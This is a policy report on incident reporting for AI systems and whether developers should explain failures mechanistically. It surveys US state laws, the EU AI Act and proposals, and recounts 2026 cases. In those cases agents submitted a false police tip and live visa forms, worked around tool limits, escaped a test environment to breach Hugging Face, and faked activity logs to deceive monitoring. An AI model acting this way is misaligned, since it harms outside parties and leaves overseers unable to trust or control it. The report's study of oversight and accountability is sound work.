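# Should AI developers be required to explain the internal causes of AI failures?

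## What an AI incident report contains and what a mechanistic one would add

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or acts outside its assigned task, the company that trained it may have a legal duty to tell a public authority. Such duties mostly cover what happened, when, and with what effect. They seldom require the company to find out why the system acted as it did. Whether the law should also require a cause became a practical question in 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had acted on real websites and computer systems in ways nobody had asked for. A harder question is whether companies should have to explain what happened inside the model. A legislature could in principle require this, because researchers can now read some of what a model computes before it acts.

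A small case from Philadelphia has most of the features that matter. Anthropic, an American company that trains a family of AI models called Claude, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected real web pages and then performed them. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the fields for a name and contact details empty.

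Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model had to judge for itself what counted as destructive. A person with the same instructions would probably have seen that a false witness statement in a murder case did.

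Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to the police. (Anthropic's note gives 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete".) The police, who had not known about the submission, then searched their website's tip records and found that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to the Associated Press report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (Fortune, 2026). They did not explain why. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, so a reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an event would have covered only the last nine days.

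Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. The tip was one of several cases. Claude models had also run commands on an outside server, reached data protected by a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web-fetching tool. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model went to the live State Department website and submitted the real form there. It filed twenty incomplete visa applications, one in May and nineteen in August according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department processed none of them.

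Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had assessed a month earlier in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Its omissions are harder to excuse on security grounds. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many incidents there were, how many records it reviewed or how often the behaviours occurred, and that it was investigating and reporting on its own product.

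### Five answers to "why did it happen?"

The question of why the Philadelphia police received a false tip has at least five kinds of answer. A full explanation would include all of them, but they differ considerably in how hard they are to obtain and how far anyone can check them.

The simplest part of an incident report is the sequence of events. Here, the test selected a page, the page had a form, and the model wrote a tip and sent it. An investigator gets this from the transcript, the record of a model's inputs, outputs, tool use and written reasoning during a run. Anthropic gave the sequence for this case in some detail, including the tip's wording. For other cases, it withheld names and cut detail, partly at the request of the organisations involved and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

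Another explanation lies in the instructions and the environment. The list of prohibitions did not cover forms, and the test ran on live pages. A change to either could have prevented the tip. Anthropic gave this explanation too. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's report, relays its view that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have prevented some of the failures. The company added that better wording in tests cannot be the whole remedy, because people often give models vague tasks in ordinary use.

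People at Anthropic made the choices behind the instructions. They decided to let a model act on real pages, and decided what to monitor while it did so. The company has only partly explained these choices. It said that developers commonly run public web-search tests on the live internet because the web is hard to imitate offline, and because scores are comparable only if everyone runs the test in the same way. It also described its own search for problems, which began in July with transcripts of cybersecurity tests and moved to milder cases only after the company had looked for severe ones. That order probably accounts for much of the 72 days. An outside investigator would also want to know who approved the list of prohibitions and whether anyone had raised the matter of forms beforehand. The published accounts of the tip do not cover either question.

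The training that shaped the behaviour is a different sort of cause, because it took place months before the event. Models acquire many of their abilities through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a flawed exercise rewards finding a loophole, the model may learn that loopholes work and use them elsewhere. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Park reports that Anthropic offered it as background to the October cases. Anthropic also described most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This description fits the visa applications well but the tip badly, because the form was available to Haiku 4.5 and no rule forbade using it. Neither reward hacking nor persistence identifies which part of the training made a model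 ready to invent a witness. Fortune reported that Anthropic was nevertheless modifying its training.

### Inside the model

The remaining part is the computation that produced the tip. A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model processes text by combining it with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations, and they are different for every input. Neither the weights nor the activations come with labels in English. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations.

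Many models also write out reasoning before or between their actions. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the transcript. The model generates it like the rest of its output, so it is not a direct record of the computation and can leave out something that influenced the result.

What an investigator can study depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, as any chatbot user can. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and activations. The Philadelphia police had neither kind of access, only an entry in a tip log, while Anthropic had the weights and the transcript. A developer that keeps both can run the recorded text through the model again months later and recompute the activations. If it discards either one, that internal evidence is lost.

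Evidence from the model's activations might help explain why Claude sent the tip. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's reading that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company said that its view of the cases "may change with further analysis". Suppose that reading is right, and the activations represented the page as a mock exercise. Alternatively, suppose they represented a real police force with real readers, and the model sent the tip anyway. The words on the form could be identical in both cases, but the remedies would differ. A model that mistakes a live page for an exercise needs clearer signals or no access to live pages, whereas a model that knowingly deceives the police has a fault that would carry over into other work.

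Developers already make readings of roughly this kind in tests before release. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure Anthropic used for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly an internal state is present and whether it bears on what the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. For evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more. Some of this awareness never appears in anything a model writes, which is the best argument for examining a model's internals. However, cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour.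 A reading that links a state to a choice suggests a possible cause, but investigators need a further test to show that the choice would have been different without the state.

Bot Mutiny records no internal finding in Anthropic's explanation of the tip, and the company acted without waiting for one. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, built tools that blocked every case it had described, and began to move its internal agents (models that act through tools, with little supervision) onto centrally managed infrastructure. This counts against requiring developers to explain the computation, because they can do a great deal to prevent a repeat without knowing what happened inside the model. The lack of an internal finding matters more for the modified training. If nobody knows which internal state led to the tip,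 it is hard to say whether the new training has removed that state or only made one of its effects rarer.

### What counts as an incident, and what counts as a report

In this report, a developer is the company that trains a model, and a deployer is whoever puts the model to use. Anthropic was both in the Philadelphia case. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, and a near-miss is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. The tip is a borderline case. It did slight harm by putting false information into a police record. It was a near-miss for a homicide investigation, which it could have harmed if it had not landed in a spam folder.

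There are three levels of incident report. A notification briefly states that an incident happened, when it happened, which system was involved and what the effects were. A causal report explains why the incident happened, using any available evidence, which may include the transcript, the instructions, the organisation's decisions and the training. A mechanistic report is a causal report that includes findings about the computations inside the model that produced the behaviour. Anthropic's account of the tip, as far as the press reported it, was causal but not mechanistic.

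In October 2026 the US government adopted a narrower term, "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, by which the operator defines the task or keeps human oversight. It counts whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies also ask developers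 to preserve evidence and analyse root causes.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent can also make an unauthorised payment, move a machine or contact a stranger without compromising any computer, and the police in Philadelphia saw no sign of a breach.

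"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a text that the agent reads, or someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting action as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer defends this exclusion by arguing that the events differ in kind, even when the headlines are similar, because only in an attack is someone trying to make the system misbehave. The attacker and the failed defence also explain much of an attack. Without an attacker, the explanation has to come from the instructions, the organisation, the training or the model itself. The exclusion is awkward to apply because a developer must already have made one finding about cause, that nobody planted the instruction, before it can classify an event.

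The visa applications clearly fit the federal definition, since the model had a practice form to work on but crossed into a live government process. The tip is more doubtful because Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on real pages and carry them out. A lawyer could argue that the operator had directed the submission, or at least had not ruled it out. The argument for counting the tip depends on the word "implicit", because the company surely never meant its model to send false evidence to the police.

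Different people also want different explanations. In July, the Philadelphia police needed the sequence of events. A business about to let the same model fill in forms for its customers would care more about the training. Bot Mutiny quotes a statement in which Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification. A developer's account alone can't provide that. A legislature therefore has to decide which explanations the law should compel (the sequence of events, the instructions and environment, the organisation's choices, the training or the computation inside the model), who should provide them, and who should receive them.

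## What the law now makes developers report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents involving their most advanced models. The state laws require only a notification, while under the European rules developers are also expected to look for root causes. A root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened, and correcting it should prevent similar incidents. An incident may have several root causes. All of these laws cover a narrow set of events. Only one of the state laws was in force in the summer of 2026, and according to the officials who administer it, it did not cover that year's best-known AI incident.

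### Three states, one definition

California acted first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York finalized its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are broadly capable models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. They put extra duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

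A developer has to report any "critical safety incident". The three laws define this term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the official text of SB 315, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
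- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

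Neither the false tip in Philadelphia nor the visa applications would have come close to requiring a report. Nobody was hurt, and if Claude deceived anyone, it was the police, not Anthropic. A small model such as Haiku 4.5 may not count as a frontier model, depending on how much computation went into it. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but do not require it.

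When an incident does qualify, the report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident meets the legal definition, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms also record whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items requires the developer to explain the cause, because the "reasons" only justify the legal classification. A developer could report that a model had deceptively evaded its monitoring without saying why it did so. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, and the reporting sections give the state agencies no power to ask it further questions.

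The deadlines suit this kind of report. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to the copy of its reporting section on the legal site Counsel Stack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Hardly anyone could establish within 72 hours why a model acted as it did, so a state that wanted to know the cause would have to require a second, later report.

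Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements, with "post-critical safety incident information" as an example. The office could therefore require a causal report by regulation, without new legislation, though only for incidents that meet the high threshold.

All three laws can also require an explanation of causes indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that includes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Under these provisions, it must do a root-cause analysis after every such incident only if its framework promises one. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, and the auditor's report must explain any material deviation from the framework rules "and its rationale". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced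 AI models and publishes a comparison of these laws, describes this as a procedural audit, which checks whether the developer followed the required processes and not whether its models are safe. An Illinois auditor could report that a company had dropped a promised investigation, and why, but would have no duty to carry it out.

The fines are small for the large developers that face them. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they don't face these fines.

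### Europe's root-cause analysis

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents. These are usually models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure, although the European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. A Code of Practice sets out the details, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

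The Code's reporting threshold is much lower than the states'. A single death is enough, as is a serious cybersecurity breach that injures nobody. According to METR, signatories must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. This timetable gives them time to investigate and report what they find, unlike a single notification after 72 hours.

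Signatories' reports must also include a "root cause analysis", the chain of events, any patterns they detected while monitoring the model on the market, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. Under the Code's Measure 9.2, the analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, with guidance on what to include.

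The Code does not define a method for the analysis or a standard of proof. Signatories do not have to perform a counterfactual re-run, in which they repeat the task many times with one condition changed to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Nor do they have to let an outsider check the conclusion. A developer could blame a vague instruction and a broken monitor and fairly claim to have complied, even if the model would have done the same thing with a clear instruction. This is a weakness because an instruction is much easier to blame than a training process, and easier to fix.

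The root-cause duty is in the Code, not the Act. Article 55 of the Act refers only to relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, and it could argue that those means need not include a root-cause analysis.

Article 73 of the Act imposes a separate duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. They must report serious incidents to national authorities and then investigate. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would also be useful for general-purpose models, since a developer under pressure to fix a model may destroy evidence of what was wrong with it. But the high-risk duties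 do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). And because Article 73 applies based on what a system is for, it would rarely cover a general-purpose model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Required contents | Must state a cause? | Maximum penalty |
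|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether from internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Same as California | No, but the regulator may add requirements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
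| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolution | Chain of events, root-cause analysis, patterns from monitoring, corrective measures | Yes, for signatories of the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

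### The breach that California did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. California's law was in force and OpenAI is a Californian company. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the newspaper that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

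The office's reading is defensible, but the statute does not settle the matter. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed its elements in July and thought the agents had arguably used deception, although the public facts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought the exception for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI, because the company had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties.

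Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an investigation that found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is a clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But it was not on a catastrophic scale, and the law doesn't specify how close to a catastrophe an incident must come before it "demonstrates" a greater risk of one.

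The order in which these facts came out shows a flaw in the reporting requirement. A developer can't know whether it must report until it decides whether its model was deceptive. That may take a full investigation, which no state law requires. Arnold and Llerena also argue that a law should not make this kind of information a condition of reporting, because incident reporting exists to produce it. They would base the duty to report on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Under that test, a surprising break-in by an unreleased model would clearly have to be reported.

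OpenAI did file a report with the EU, but about a different event. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* is about agents that took over a German website in May. Outside researchers found the incident, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. The Commission stressed that OpenAI should be precise about its remedies, which The Next Web takes as a sign that officials were reading the report for its substance.

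It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under European rules. The breach fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches far better than it fits anything in California's list. But Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The breach may therefore fall outside both laws. California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, but only in cases of very grave harm or proven deception. Europe's covers lesser harm but may not apply to a model before its release.

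California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask about causes without an incident report. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes how he opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security. The state sued on 16 November. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The allegation concerns the company's choices, a kind of cause that SB 53's incident reports leave out entirely, and the state is pursuing it through a lawsuit after the damage was done. By the time of the suit, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

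### The federal government asks but does not require

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found in mid-September that developers had no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, although a member of Congress had introduced a bill to create one. Older laws apply to some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Both kinds of law focus on losses of money or data, so a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell anyone if nobody outside the company suffers a loss.

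The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, which Duball calls a self-regulatory framework. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company can meet both deadlines without explaining any past failure. How much the auditors add will depend on whether the standards include incident investigation among the controls to check.

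The ten key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October come closer to the subject. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The response stage includes both shutting down the unwanted activity and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. Pairing them is sensible, because an engineer who shuts down an agent and wipes its environment may also erase the best record of what it did. Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The last three cover contact with affected parties, notice to the government and publication.

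Some of the advice on preparation would also make a later causal report easier to write. Developers should give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits, so that an investigator could compare the agent's conduct with them. They should also set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses in advance, rehearse their response and reporting, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The owner of a hijacked website could have used such a channel. But the agencies have not settled on a common severity scale, which they list as future work.

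These practices cover far more events than any of the state laws do, because an event can count as a control incident even if nobody is injured and there is no victim outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach easily qualifies. But the law doesn't require developers to follow these practices.

That could change under the state laws. Each of the three states can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then choose to comply with the federal standard instead. A developer that does so violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. If a state decided that the October practices met this test, their request to analyse evidence could become an enforceable duty. This would be harder in Illinois, which also requires independent audits. Few developers would be likely to choose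 the federal standard if it demanded more than the state's.

### How far the duties reach into the cause

Of the five kinds of answer to "why did it happen?", the American incident reports cover only the sequence of events, and only in summary. The European Code covers the full sequence, along with the instructions and the environment, because signatories must describe the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Its wording about contributing factors is broad enough to include an organisation's choices or a model's training, but a signatory that left them out would not clearly be in breach. Of the three levels of report, the states require a notification and the Code requires a causal report.

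No law now in force requires a mechanistic report. According to METR, the Code provides that those who evaluate a model for systemic risk should have adequate access to it, which may include its activations and chain of thought where security allows. The Code thus treats white-box access as sometimes necessary for judging what a model might do, but does not call for it when a signatory explains an incident. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this does not clearly require them to keep the weights and the transcript, which any later examination of the model's internals would need.

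## Proposals for compulsory investigation and the argument behind them

Researchers, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed various ways to learn more from AI failures, from a national database to a standing investigation agency. Most of the proposals rest on roughly the same argument, which has five premises:

1. Serious AI failures will recur unless someone establishes their causes.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence about those causes.
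3. When disclosure is voluntary, developers leave important causes unexamined.
4. A proper investigation can find the causes.
5. The benefit of finding them exceeds the cost in secrecy, legal liability and effort.

If all five are true, the law should compel somebody to investigate serious failures. The argument does not establish who should investigate. It also does not show that the investigator must look inside the model, because transcripts, instructions and company records might explain enough.

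### How well the premises hold up

Advocates usually support the premise about recurrence with examples from other industries. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites transport, where investigative boards identify root causes and their findings inform safety measures. But the premise is too strong as it stands. Anthropic stopped its tests from repeating the false homicide tip by cutting off their internet access, without any finding about the model's internals. Such a fix works against a failure that someone has already seen, but it does little about the same tendency in a customer's agent that needs the internet to do its job. The premise is therefore most plausible for causes that lie in the model or its training, because every copy of the model carries them.

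The premise that developers hold most of the evidence needs a similar qualification. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They found that information about incidents is often spread among many parties, and they expect the same of AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

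Both findings are mainly about noticing that something has gone wrong. Explaining the failure is a separate task, for which the developer usually has the weights, the training records and, if the incident happened in its own tests, the transcript. When a product is in ordinary use, the deployer may hold the instructions and permissions, and the victim of a break-in has its own server logs. A duty that fell only on developers would not cover the evidence held by deployers and victims.

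There is more disagreement about whether voluntary disclosure leaves causes unexamined. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that it does. Kara grants that the voluntary investigations of that summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, identified concrete lessons, but says they were limited in scope and left important questions open. He also points out that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

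*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples of slow disclosure. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

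These cases support compulsory notification more strongly than compulsory investigation. OpenAI apologised for the Australian delay and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. A law that required a causal report without also requiring early notification could make such delays worse.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). This supports the premise, but the groups asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, not specifically for an investigation after each serious incident. An audit of a company's practices might never examine why a particular model behaved as it did.

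Critics of new mandates mostly dispute the last premise, about costs. Most of those who doubt that an investigation can find the causes are researchers who favour better incident reporting.

### From a database to an investigation agency

The least demanding proposal is a national incident database, advocated by the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Under the plan described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near-misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs the group's work on US policy, said companies "could investigate the root cause if they see multiple incidents". The database would supply cases for comparison,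 but nobody would have to investigate them. Under Jeanmarie's criteria, reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary.

StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework from the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme of the Aspen Institute. Michelle Sipics wrote the framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox that exempts companies from some rules while regulators watch how their products perform. An investigation would begin when a generative AI system's development, deployment or outputs caused direct harm. State officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root cause together, to prevent a repeat rather than to punish anyone. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings, much as the National Transportation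 Safety Board publishes its reports on air crashes.

A pledge is weaker than a legal power to demand documents, but Utah would still have some leverage, since it could presumably make the exemption depend on cooperation. It would have no such leverage over a developer that never applied to join. The inquiry also might not be independent, because the developer would help run it. In an independent investigation, someone other than the developer controls the conclusions.

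Independence was the main point of an early proposal by CSET. An independent agency would investigate the root cause of any significant incident and recommend safety measures. CSET also recommended three channels of incident reports: mandatory ones from organisations, voluntary ones from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. It concluded that no single channel was enough after looking at healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET did not specify what evidence the agency could demand, and it left the contents of the reports to later work. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Dixon and Frase proposes that reports cover the type of incident, the harm, technical data, those affected and the surrounding context.

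GovAI makes the most direct case for compulsory investigation, in seven recommendations to policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near-misses
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses
- require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did what
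- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which are legal promises that the authorities will not use a candid report against its author in specified ways
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry hears the lessons

Whether an incident scheme covers tests and internal use matters a great deal after 2026. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legally mandated scheme that would cover threats to national security only after a model was deployed. Such a scheme would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

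GovAI also identifies a gap in the European rules that a root-cause duty does not fill. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU law does not require an external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The authorities can still choose to investigate, and Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office did so after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Kara wants an investigation to follow automatically once an incident is serious enough.

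None of GovAI's seven recommendations uses the word "mechanistic" or mentions a model's internals. But the recommendation on preserving data could still determine whether a mechanistic report is possible, depending on whether the law covered the model's weights as well as logs and transcripts.

### One system for learning, another for blame

Wei and Heim offer seven dimensions for designing a reporting system, but do not recommend a particular trigger or investigator. The dimensions are the system's policy goal; who submits and who receives reports; whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents; how close an event must come to harm; whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory; whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous; and what the recipient does next. For the recipient, they list information sharing, public disclosure, audit and regulatory action. They do not list investigating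 the cause as a separate option, although an audit might include it.

A reporting system can aim at learning, so that people avoid repeating a failure, or at accountability, so that whoever was responsible is penalized or has to change. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because the two goals often require opposite designs. For example, if companies report voluntarily to an agency that can also fine them, many will stay quiet to avoid a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may take separate systems.

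The Aspen framework clearly prioritises learning. GovAI's package also tries to encourage learning, through a safe harbour for candour, but adds compulsory reports and checks on fixes. This combination is harder to run than either system alone, but under a purely voluntary system a developer could choose to say nothing.

### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal duty to report critical safety incidents. Its definition of these incidents resembles the one in the three state laws, but those laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill lists "loss of control of such model" without that condition and does not define the phrase. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents left a test environment and broke into another company, would probably have counted and required a report within 72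 hours.

That report would have to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the cause. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could add to these requirements by regulation. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but the incident provisions include no power to demand documents or question staff. The reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and Congress would get an anonymised annual summary. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

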